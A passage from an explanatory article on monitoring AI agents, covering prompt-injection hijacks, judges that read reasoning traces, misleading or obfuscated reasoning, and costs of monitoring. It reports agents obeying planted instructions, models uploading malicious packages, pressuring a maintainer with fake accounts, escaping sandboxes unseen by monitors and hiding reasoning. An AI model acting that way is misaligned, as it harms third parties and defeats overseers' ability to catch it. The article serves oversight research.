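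SmolLM3-3B was erratic with or without thinking. In one run it wrote that the planted request was unrelated to its task, then sent the attacker money in its next call. The drop in $V$ is less certain for Qwen3-14B and Gemini than for Qwen3-8B, because their margins of error on the study's main measure just include zero.

Thinking made the Qwen3 models safer but made Nemotron and Gemini easier to hijack, perhaps partly because it made them more competent. When Debenedetti and colleagues first tested AgentDojo, more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, and the researchers noted that weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when they try. Thinking may have helped Nemotron complete both the user's task and the planted one. A much stronger model shows a faint sign of the same effect. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the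 time before safeguards engaged*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards on succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking and never without it, though a gap that small could easily be chance.

The method only works on agents that an attack fools fairly often. DeepSeek-V4-Flash obeyed the injection in 1 of 120 reruns, which leaves almost no variation to divide up. The study therefore provides little evidence about the best current agents, and a developer would need stronger attacks to measure them.

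### How the reasoning settles the rest

Jia and colleagues ran a second round of reruns on the states where the first round had disagreed, to see when the outcome gets settled. They took each run's reasoning at the exposure step, cut it off after 30%, 50% or 70% of its length, and had the agent continue from there four times. If three of the four continuations obey the injection, the agent's chance of obeying from that point is about 75%.

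Let $q_b$ be that chance for run $b$, after a given share of its reasoning. The share of the remaining variation that the partial reasoning has settled is

$$D = \frac{\sum_s \operatorname{Var}_{b \in s}[q_b]}{\sum_s p(s)\,(1-p(s))}.$$

$D$ is 0 if the partial traces from a state all leave the same chance of a hijack, and 1 if each of them makes the outcome certain. On banking, $D$ was 0.36 after 30% of the reasoning, 0.55 after 50% and 0.62 after 70%.

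As a hypothetical example of a value of 0.36, suppose the agent is hijacked half the time in some state. After 30% of the reasoning, half of the partial traces lead to a hijack 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, so the reasoning so far has shifted the odds considerably but not settled the outcome. The variance of $q$ is then 0.3², or 0.09, and dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 gives 0.36.

$D$ covers only what exposure left open, so the share of all the variation settled by a given point is

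$$V + (1-V)\,D.$$

For Qwen3-8B on banking, $V$ with thinking is 0.66. The settled share of the variation is 0.78 (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.36) after 30% of the reasoning. Based on Jia and colleagues' unrounded figures, it rises to 0.84 after 50% and 0.87 after 70%, which leaves about an eighth of the variation still open.

$D$ rose at a similar pace for Qwen3-8B on Slack (0.37, 0.48 and 0.65). It rose later for Qwen3-14B on banking, where it hardly changed between 30% and 50% of the reasoning (0.30 and 0.32) and then roughly doubled to 0.66 by 70%.

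These results are fairly good evidence that the written reasoning influences what the agent does. Each continuation starts with only the context and the partial trace, so whatever shifts the odds must be in the text, even if a reader can't recognise it. For states in which every rerun ended the same way, the experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning mattered. The agent may have reasoned its way to the same answer each time, or justified a choice it would have made anyway.

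In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a similar build-up in a hint experiment. They took 40 traces in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it, copied progressively longer openings of each trace into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each opening. The longer the opening, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint seems to have influenced the answer through many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", for example, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

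Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report a more sudden process in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. Across several families of reasoning models, the answer often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Both findings can be true because $D$ is an average over more than a hundred runs, so it would rise smoothly even if each run committed abruptly at a different point. But Macar and colleagues also followed individual traces, so the type of task probably matters too.

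There is also evidence that models choose before they reason. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a probe on two small models predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90, before the model began reasoning. However, that score compares different requests, only some of which suit the available tools. Jia and colleagues call this variation between states, and Qwen3-8B also had plenty of it. A probe can recognise which requests call for a tool without being able to predict how two runs of the same request will differ. The early signal does have some causal effect, since strengthening or suppressing it flipped up to 79% of the choices in one setting.

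### The best score a judge could get

Even a judge that reads the agent's reasoning perfectly will make mistakes while part of the outcome is still undecided. Jia and colleagues estimated how well such a judge could do, which gives an upper limit for real judges.

The study first had to remove the credit that a judge gets for spotting dangerous situations. After reading 30% of the reasoning on banking tasks, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.58 across all pairs of hijacked and safe runs. Replacing each run's score with the average score for its exposure state raised the AUROC to 0.64. GPT-4o could tell to some extent which states were risky, but it was close to guessing which run from a given state would go wrong. The study therefore compares a hijacked run only with safe runs from the same state, so a judge that ignores the reasoning scores exactly 0.5.

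The best possible judge ranks the runs from a state by their true chance of a hijack. In the invented state from earlier, half of the partial traces have an 80% chance of ending in a hijack and half have a 20% chance. We pick one run from this state that ended in a hijack and one that did not.

- In 64% of such pairs, the hijacked run had the riskier trace, and the judge ranks the pair correctly.
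- In 32%, both runs had the same chance, and the judge can only toss a coin.
- In 4%, the safe run had the riskier trace, and the judge gets it wrong.

The judge's AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If it stopped every run with a riskier trace, it would prevent 80% of the hijacks and interrupt 20% of the safe runs. Reading the traces better would not improve these results.

The measured ceiling on banking was 0.78 after 30% of the reasoning, 0.88 after 50% and 0.90 after 70%. The ceiling is estimated from only four continuations per trace, so it is probably slightly low, and a judge can occasionally score above it.

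Comparing runs from the same state is the right way to measure what the reasoning adds. A judge can also help developers by identifying which documents are dangerous, and this comparison doesn't measure that.

### How real judges compared

Five prompted judges read the partial reasoning and estimated the chance that the agent would obey. Two were cheap (GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking off) and three were strong (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking on). GPT-5 also judged simulated actions, a different task in which it read the agent's tool calls in the four continuations and estimated whether they followed a planted instruction. These are the within-state AUROCs for Qwen3-8B on banking.

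| Judge | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated ceiling | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking off | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking on | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5, simulated actions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The full comparison also covers Slack and Qwen3-14B. The cheap judges fell significantly short of the ceiling in all 15 combinations of judge, cut-off and setting, and the strong judges did so in 3 of 18. GPT-5 with simulated actions did not fall significantly short in any of its nine combinations.

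The figure of 3 in 18 slightly overstates how well the strong judges did. Each setting had only 32 to 39 states, so a judge could fall well below the ceiling without the gap being statistically significant. The strong judges' gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.17. They clearly beat the cheap judges but did not extract all the information in the reasoning.

The prompt for the judges that read reasoning also described the planted instruction, so they only had to predict whether the agent would follow it. A deployed judge would first have to detect that the agent had read an injection. Another test gives an idea of how much this information helps. GPT-4o judged simulated actions and scored 0.17 to 0.38 below the ceiling because it couldn't distinguish planted actions from requested ones. When its prompt included the instruction, it scored within 0.06 of the ceiling. The judges of reasoning did not see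 the user's request or the document that contained the injection, which a deployed judge could have. Even so, their scores probably overstate how well a deployed judge would do.

The cheap judges often misread evidence they were shown. In 33 banking traces, the original run and all four continuations from halfway through the reasoning obeyed the injection. Both cheap judges gave 9 of these a risk score below 30 out of 100 at that point, although 7 of the 9 had already discussed the planted instruction. In one, the agent wondered whether the attacker's account number was a different account or a typing error. Both cheap judges rated this trace as having almost no risk, while all three strong judges flagged it. Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict the agent's next call before giving a score cut its shortfall from 0.22–0.25 to 0.08–0.11, so some of the weakness came from the prompt.

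Strong judges' misses were more understandable. After 30% of the reasoning, about half of the traces they wrongly scored as low risk had not mentioned the injection. In one case from later in the reasoning, the injection asked the agent to change the account password. The agent discussed last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. It did not mention a password, but it then changed the password in the original run and in all four continuations. Five out of five could happen by chance even if only most runs from that state ended this way. Still, the text contained no sign of the password change, and every judge that read it scored the risk near zero.

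A judge should also not treat a mention of the injection as a sign of obedience. In nearly half of the runs where the agent resisted the attack, it discussed the injection too, and did so early. Early reasoning mostly shows whether the agent has noticed the planted text, and an agent that has noticed it may still obey or resist it.

### Judging simulated actions

GPT-5's results with simulated actions are near-perfect partly because it judged the same four continuations used to compute the ceiling, which is based on how many of them obeyed the injection. The results mainly show that GPT-5 can recognise a planted action. This is still useful because a live system could sample its own continuations in the same way. A single continuation gave an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77 after 30% of the reasoning.

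Simulation costs more, and it also requires a faithful copy of every service the agent uses, so that the agent can carry out the simulated calls harmlessly. Jia and colleagues also tried a version that checks only the calls in the current turn and executes nothing. It fell significantly short of the ceiling in 3 of 9 cells, because an agent sometimes obeys an injection a few turns after reading it. They tested both versions on stored continuations, but not yet with a live agent.

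A judge can detect a hijacking much more easily once the agent has written the call itself. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised planted calls with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. A system that can hold a call until the judge replies may not need an earlier warning. Early warning matters more when a developer wants to save the run by correcting the agent's reasoning, for example by restating the user's task.

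### How much warning is that in practice?

A live judge can't be set to run 30% of the way through an agent's reasoning, because the total length isn't known until the reasoning ends. The length of a trace cut by percentage also hints at the outcome, because it is proportional to the final length, and agents that obeyed the injection tended to reason for longer. Final length alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.63.

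Counting tokens avoids this problem, and it makes early detection look harder on some tasks. On Slack, where the typical trace was 834 tokens long, the strong judges reached 0.77 to 0.78 after 256 tokens. On banking, where the typical trace was 1,432 tokens long, no judge of reasoning did better than 0.62 after 512 tokens, and the strong ones reached 0.81 to 0.82 only after 1,024.

When the model doesn't think before acting, a judge may get no warning. In 29% of the hijacked banking runs, Qwen3-8B made the harmful call in the same step in which it read the injection. Some earlier test set-ups put the descriptions of the agent's tools after the newest document, so a probe can detect trouble while the model is still reading those descriptions. That extra time disappeared when Jia and colleagues used the model's normal layout, in which the newest document comes last.

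### Do a model's activations give an earlier warning?

Before the experiments, Jia and colleagues wrote down four claims and the results that would support them. Two claims held: that the early warning in some set-ups comes from the layout, and that thinking lowers $V$. The third claim, that cheap judges would reach an AUROC of 0.70 within states by 30% of the reasoning, failed because they scored between 0.52 and 0.65. The fourth, that during the first 20% probes on the agent's activations would beat classifiers trained on its text, also failed. Jia and colleagues added the strong judges, the reruns from partial reasoning and the simulated actions afterwards to try to explain the failures, so those results need repeating.

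The probes showed no clear advantage over a simple word-frequency classifier in any of five settings, with differences in AUROC from −0.07 to +0.03. Later in the reasoning, their results were inconsistent. On banking, after 30% of the reasoning, a probe nearly matched the ceiling for Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.77, but scored only 0.57 for Qwen3-14B, which had fewer runs to train on.

This seems to conflict with *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), in which a probe outperformed GPT-4.1 and human readers at predicting whether a model would comply with a harmful request, sometimes 50 sentences before the reasoning ended. But the paper's scores pool many different requests, so the probe can score higher by recognising the requests that a model tends to comply with. Jia and colleagues' measure removes that advantage. Both results can be right,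 because a probe may be good at spotting risky situations early but no better than text at predicting how a particular run will turn out.

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) examined how early a different fault can be predicted, in which an agent takes an action it isn't permitted to take. Just after the agent read the fact that ruled out the action, a probe of its activations predicted the violation with an AUROC of 0.58, slightly better than a judge of its reasoning or a text classifier. While the agent was writing its plan, the text classifier did better than the probe. Immediately before the action, the probe reached 0.94, but the judge scored about 0.02 higher. Activations may therefore predict violations slightly better than text before the agent has written much, but not once it has written its plan.

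### Why one run is not enough

Most tests of agents run each task once and record whether the attack worked. With thinking off, a single run is usually adequate, because two runs from the same state agreed 90% to 99% of the time for the Qwen3 models, Nemotron and Llama-3.1-8B. With thinking on, agreement for the Qwen3 models and Nemotron fell to between 65% and 94%, so a single run's label is less reliable.

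If an agent obeys an injection with probability $p$, two runs agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For $p = 0.8$, two runs agree 68% of the time, and one run in five gives the less likely result. Qwen3-8B's averages on the travel suite were nearly identical, with 68% agreement and 19% of single runs giving the less likely result. A majority vote would need 11 runs per task to give the more likely result with 90% reliability for Qwen3-8B on travel, and 17 for Nemotron on banking.

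Overall hijack rates were much steadier, because errors on individual tasks largely cancel out, but small differences between rates were still unsteady. For example, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's hijack rate on travel by 4.6 percentage points, but a test with one run per task would have shown an increase 14% of the time.

The same instability appears outside security tests. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of the tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail across runs. Results are more likely to differ across five runs than across two, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 35%.

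An agent may obey an injection in one run and resist it in another, even from the same starting state. This variation matters much more for a judge that predicts hijacking than for one that reads a finished trajectory, where the outcome is already known. If a judge correctly gives a run an 80% chance of being hijacked and the agent happens to resist, a label based on that single run counts the warning as a false alarm. A judge trained on such labels learns partly from noise. Developers can avoid this by running the agent several times from each exposure state and using the share of runs that obeyed the injection as the label.

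## Can the reasoning itself mislead the judge?

Judges usually do better when they can see an agent's reasoning, but an argument for a bad action in that reasoning can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Small judges seem to be the easiest to mislead. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that some monitors it had built for its own models would also have accepted a false argument from one of those models.

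Reasoning usually helps the judge, according to *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. In practical settings, judges that read the reasoning did better than judges that saw only the actions. Longer traces were typically easier to judge.

Extra information can mislead a real judge, which may give it too much weight, whereas an ideal judge could always ignore it. Suppose the travel agent books Hotel B, which is cheap but not refundable. The manager's request and the booking are enough to show the fault. But the trace contains this argument: "The manager mostly cares about price, and hotels usually refund people who ask, so B meets the condition in practice." A judge that accepts it will pass a booking it would have flagged without the trace.

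*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a judge can fail. The judge may fail to extract the information in the trace, or it may extract that information and still reach a worse verdict than the best possible judge would. The hotel example is mostly the second kind, because the trace states openly what the agent is about to do and the judge draws the wrong conclusion.

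### A model trained one way and instructed another

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied how such arguments arise and how they affect a judge. They trained five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. One learned to comply with harmful requests. The other four each learned to recommend one kind of option to users facing a choice: the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff or the delayed payoff. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, each with reasoning and an answer. Training then made responses like the best-scoring one more likely and responses like the worst-scoring one less likely.

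The researchers then gave each model a "constitution", a list of principles in its prompt that were the opposite of what it had learned. As training progressed, the models followed the constitution less often and increasingly reinterpreted it to fit their trained behaviour. In one trace, a model concluded that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help to combat racism.

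This is motivated reasoning, but it may still be faithful. If the model reached its answer through that argument, the trace is an accurate record of a bad process, and even a perfect test for unfaithfulness would not flag it.

Howe and Carroll used the original Llama 3 8B Instruct as the judge. In one test it saw only the constitution and the final answer, and in a second test it also saw the reasoning. They counted the violations that the judge flagged in the first test but passed in the second. This count rose during training in all five settings. When the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger model that reasoned before giving its verdict, the count stayed between 0 and 2 out of about 60 test cases throughout training.

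The rising count doesn't prove that the traces became more persuasive. An agent that violates its constitution in 10 of 60 cases can mislead the judge about at most 10 of them, while one that violates it in 50 cases has many more chances. The count also covers only the harm that reasoning does. If reading the reasoning makes a judge catch $b$ violations that it would have missed, and miss $c$ that it would have caught, its recall over $n$ violations changes by

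$$\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

Howe and Carroll report only $c$, so their experiment shows that reasoning can mislead a small judge, but not that the judge would do better overall without the reasoning. They also ran each experiment once and give no margins of error.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between the judges comes from size. Gemini was a newer model from another developer and had its reasoning mode on, whereas the small judge, Llama 3 8B, was the model Howe and Carroll had started from when training the agents. But the small judge does seem to have lacked the necessary skill. When Howe and Carroll asked it to look for motivated reasoning directly, they disagreed with a large share of its verdicts. Gemini did much better. On a five-point scale, its rating matched one researcher's on 27 of 50 traces and was within one point on 46.

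Howe and Carroll argue that larger judges are too expensive to run on everything, but that objection has weakened. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a budget model even in 2025, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes having one frontier agent monitor another as typical. Howe and Carroll also doubt that a judge can reliably see through motivated reasoning from a model as capable as itself, and this concern is harder to dismiss.

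### A misleading trace in a real incident

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from several security incidents that year. In one set, which Anthropic analysed in September, Claude models were doing hacking exercises that required them to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

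Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

Anthropic then checked which of its monitors would have caught three of the incidents.

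| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitors that read the reasoning | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Classifier that checks each proposed action | Caught | Caught | Mostly missed |
| Classifiers for hacking | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The monitors that read the reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the trace led them to judge that the environment was simulated and the actions did no real harm. The action classifier caught that incident but mostly missed the research model's. Using both methods would have caught all three incidents. The hacking classifiers' perfect record is less impressive because they flag offensive hacking in general. Judging by the actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run, including many before the model reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking exercises because they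 would flag so much of the intended work.

In another test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original had been during the run. This suggests that a judge might be harder to mislead if it assessed the tool results before reading the agent's interpretation of them.

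*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a separate incident at the UK institute. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to the maintainer of a public software project, who had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The researchers replayed the run with simulated tools and added to the agent's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and uninvolved. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16, but when asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

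Mythos 5's stated reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often invalid. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm.

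A judge could use this gap between answers and behaviour. A developer could pause an agent, ask it who would be affected by its next action, and give the reply to the judge. Guan and colleagues found that follow-up questions made agents easier to monitor. But in the experiments by Hao and colleagues described earlier, models mostly gave false explanations when asked why they had left an item off a list. Questions about facts may work better than questions about motives. Even so, the answers to factual questions are not fully reliable, since Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

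Newer models seem less prone to this fault. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning in a separate test. But these results are weaker evidence about how the models would behave on real systems, because a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct here.

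### When the judge trusts the agent's account

*Gaming the Judge* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges of web agents often trust the agent's account of events more than the screenshots. The researchers changed only the reasoning in recorded runs, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged, and measured how many more failed runs the judges accepted as successes.

Warning the judge in its prompt not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced this excess but didn't remove it. The excess fell from 27 percentage points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The warning barely helped Pixtral-12B, a small open-weight model, whose excess fell only from 36 points to 32. Having the judge first list what the task required helped less consistently. Raising Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens also cut its excess by about two-fifths.

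Judges that were harder to mislead also rejected more successful runs. Strong warnings, or removing the reasoning, lowered the share of successful runs that judges recognised by 10 to 20 points. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that these remedies mostly make judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from false claims. Even on unaltered runs, removing the reasoning lowered o4-mini's score by about 13 points. A click on an unlabelled button can be hard to interpret without the agent's stated purpose, and a strict judge may count it as a failure.

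Poor reading of images is only part of the problem, because manipulated reasoning still raised the share of failed runs that GPT-4o accepted by 17.5 percentage points when written descriptions replaced the screenshots. Khalifa and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training judges on misleading reasoning and having them check each of the agent's claims against the observations. Checking claims seems especially promising for web agents, because the record often shows whether a claim is true. If a trace says that the agent selected 30 March but the action was a click on 31 March, the judge only needs to compare the two.

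### Reasoning that leaves out the telling fact

Unlike a false claim, an omission gives the judge nothing to check. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. A judge looking for such reasoning would therefore have found none in at least 43% of each model's attacks.

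Training can make omissions more common. As Howe and Carroll report, Bowen Baker and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that models can learn to obscure their reasoning when training penalises its content. The bad behaviour may continue, and a developer who counted only open admissions would then overestimate how well the penalty was working.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that rewarding or penalising only the final output can still make a model's reasoning less informative, for two reasons. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to produce safe-looking reasoning. And because the output depends on the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

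An invented example shows how the second effect builds up. Suppose that half of a model's traces are candid and half look clean. The developer rewards safe-looking outputs, which follow 90% of the clean traces and 60% of the candid ones. If the model then learns to imitate its rewarded runs, the share of clean traces becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=60\%.$$

It is 69% after a second round and 88% after five, although nobody has scored the reasoning. The paper introduces two training changes that counter these effects and gave a better combination of task performance and readable reasoning than regular training.

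Ordinary training can make reasoning easier to judge. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that rewarding a model for answers that software can check sometimes makes its reasoning more informative as a by-product. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were very hard, and training with longer contexts could reduce them even when it improved performance. The reasoning was also consistently less informative on harder test problems, which could make it harder to oversee agents doing difficult work.

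Anthropic found biased reasoning in some records from its reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise over training, and adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced it. Howe and Carroll saw a steady increase instead. The difference is probably due in part to their training examples, all of which rewarded behaviour that the constitution later prohibited. They doubt that a leading developer would train on such data and ask what would happen if only 5% of the examples were bad.

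### Are agents becoming harder to monitor?

According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), researchers call an agent monitorable to the extent that others can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI points out that this depends on both the judge and the agent. A better judge can therefore make up for some loss of clarity in the reasoning, but not for information missing from everything it sees.

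In December 2026 the UK institute reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some had weakened faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the main figures.

The institute first measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. Much of the optimism about judges rests on tasks that force a model to write down its steps. In the hint experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, for example, models rarely concealed a hint's influence if using the hint took real computation. As models do more without written steps, fewer kinds of misbehaviour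 will have to appear in the trace.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the test gave explicit instructions, it measures models' ability to leave content out rather than how often they do so unprompted.

In a third test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model codenamed DERWENT. The Mythos 5.2 figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and it comes from a pre-release version with safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost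 all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, perhaps because a long series of unusual commands is hard to disguise as ordinary work.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's finding that biased reasoning has become less common. A model may argue for false conclusions less often and still be better at hiding its reasoning when it has an incentive to. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

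### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Developers could also train agents to be easier to judge. Anwar and colleagues propose two methods. One directly rewards the agent for reasoning that helps a monitor reach the right verdict, which requires someone to supply the right verdicts during training. The other needs no such labels. It rewards the agent when its reasoning carries a lot of information about its output. The standard measure of this is mutual information,

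$$I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z),$$

where $Z$ is the reasoning, $Y$ is the output, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits.

If an agent cheats on a coding task in half of its runs, a judge who hasn't read the trace has one bit of uncertainty about whether a given run is a cheat. If the trace always reveals cheating, reading it removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the trace and cheating is 1 bit. If the agent mentions only half of its cheats, a quarter of all traces reveal a cheat. Among the rest, the chance of cheating is one in three, and the mutual information falls to 0.31 bits. If the agent writes the same text whether or not it cheats, the mutual information is zero, and even the best judge can't learn anything from the trace about whether the agent cheated.

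Across several environments, this kind of training kept the reasoning informative even when the agent was under pressure to satisfy a monitor. It also helped limit cheating when the task's reward was badly specified. These results suggest that the damage from training pressure is at least partly avoidable.

Informative reasoning can still mislead a judge. Anwar and colleagues show that some mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary, but not sufficient, for a judge to learn anything from the reasoning. The trace that justifies booking Hotel B predicts the booking perfectly, so it would score well on this measure, and a weak judge might still accept its argument. This sort of training therefore protects more against omissions than against motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll also warn that rewarding a model for trustworthy-looking reasoning can teach it to hide the problem.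 A developer who tries either method should test the trained agent on cheats that experimenters can verify without reading the trace.

### What should the judge see first?

For most agents, a judge should probably see the actions before the reasoning. The developer can give it the user's request, the tool calls and their results, record its verdict, and then show it the reasoning. The judge can add a flag after reading the reasoning, but it should remove one only if something outside the trace supports the agent's explanation. In the Hotel B case, the judge would flag the booking and then look up the refund terms instead of relying on the claim that hotels usually give refunds. None of the studies above tested this order directly. The evidence for it comes from comparisons of judges with and without the reasoning, and from Anthropic's tests with isolated tool results.

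This rule produces more false alarms because a sound run has to pass two checks. A developer has to decide whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms, which depends on how agents behave in ordinary use as well as on the judge.

Reading the reasoning first makes more sense when there is no action to assess yet, as when a monitor tries to spot a hijack before the agent makes a call. It also makes more sense when each action looks innocent and only the purpose is wrong. An agent that copies a customer list to a shared folder may be making a backup or preparing to send the list to an outsider, and the plan in its trace may be the only early sign of which. The judge should be strong in these cases, because it has less independent evidence to check a bad argument against.

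Actions alone are often enough for a small judge that enforces a clear rule, such as a ban on sending card details to unapproved addresses. StepGuard, the 4-billion-parameter judge described earlier, matched GPT-5.4 on complete runs without reading any reasoning. Leaving the reasoning out is also sensible if a developer knows that training penalised it, or if the small judge approved bad actions in tests after reading the agent's excuses. But Mythos 5.2's silent escapes happened in a test where the monitor saw only actions. For a capable agent that could do serious damage, a developer should add a strong judge that reads the reasoning too.

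## What does judging cost, and when is a small judge enough?

A small judge is enough when it has done well on cases like the ones it will see and a missed fault would do limited harm. It usually costs less per token and answers faster than a large judge. But the total cost also depends on how often the judge rereads the agent's run and how much it writes before its verdict, and these can matter more than model size.

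### Five kinds of cost

- Tokens read: the instructions, the user's request and whatever part of the run the judge sees.
- Tokens written: a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, so a long explanation is slow.
- Delay: an agent that has to wait for approval loses time at every action.
- Hardware: a developer who runs the judge locally needs a GPU, and pays for it even when it is idle.
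- Disclosure: a judge in the cloud receives the agent's traces, which may contain private data.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026, *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*). Leaving the monitors off is also risky. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI was not running them on those evaluations.

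### Reading a run once or forty times

Suppose that an agent's run has 40 steps of 500 tokens each. A judge that reads the run once, at the end, reads 20,000 tokens. A live judge that rereads everything after each step reads 500 tokens, then 1,000, and so on up to 20,000, which adds up to

$$500\,(1+2+\dots+40) = 500\times\frac{40\times 41}{2} = 410{,}000.$$

A live judge that rereads all the reasoning after every step reads about 20 times as much as a judge that reads it once, and the gap widens with length. For 80 steps, a single reading takes 40,000 tokens and rereading after every step takes 1.62 million, about 40 times as much. The Reasoning Safety Monitor rereads everything after each step.

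Prefix caching removes much of the repetition. The server stores its intermediate results for text it has processed, and if the next request begins with the same text, it processes only what is new. In the example, it would process the 20,000 tokens of the run once and reuse stored results for the other 390,000. A provider may still charge for the reused tokens at a discount. At a tenth of the normal price, judging the run would cost as much as 59,000 tokens at full price.

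Caching works only if the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same, so a timestamp in the first line can prevent it. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a defence against injected instructions, therefore puts its fixed instructions first and the text to be checked last. When a judge checks a growing trace, new steps should likewise be added at the end of the prompt and earlier ones left unedited.

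The measured savings are smaller than the example suggests. On 96 agent runs averaging about 12,400 tokens, Ferrao and Kumar found that caching made checking every action 3.7 times faster for a judge with 27 billion parameters and 1.9 times faster for one with 4 billion. Each request probably has fixed overhead that caching doesn't remove.

A developer can also run the judge less often. A judge that rereads the run after every fifth step would read 90,000 tokens instead of 410,000, but the agent could take up to five actions before the judge checked them.

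Showing the judge less of the run is riskier. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) had penetration testers label 4,897 tool calls by agents doing security work, and 7.7% went beyond what the user had authorised. Judges that saw only a general policy and the proposed call caught almost none of these, because the limits were in the user's request. Leaving out the request can make the judge useless, and it saves little because the request is usually a small part of the run.

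### Giving a verdict without writing an explanation

Ferrao and Kumar trained two judges, called Gleipnir, that write no explanation. The judge reads the run, and software compares the scores that it gives to two possible next tokens, 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful. If those scores are $z_0$ and $z_1$, the probability of harm is

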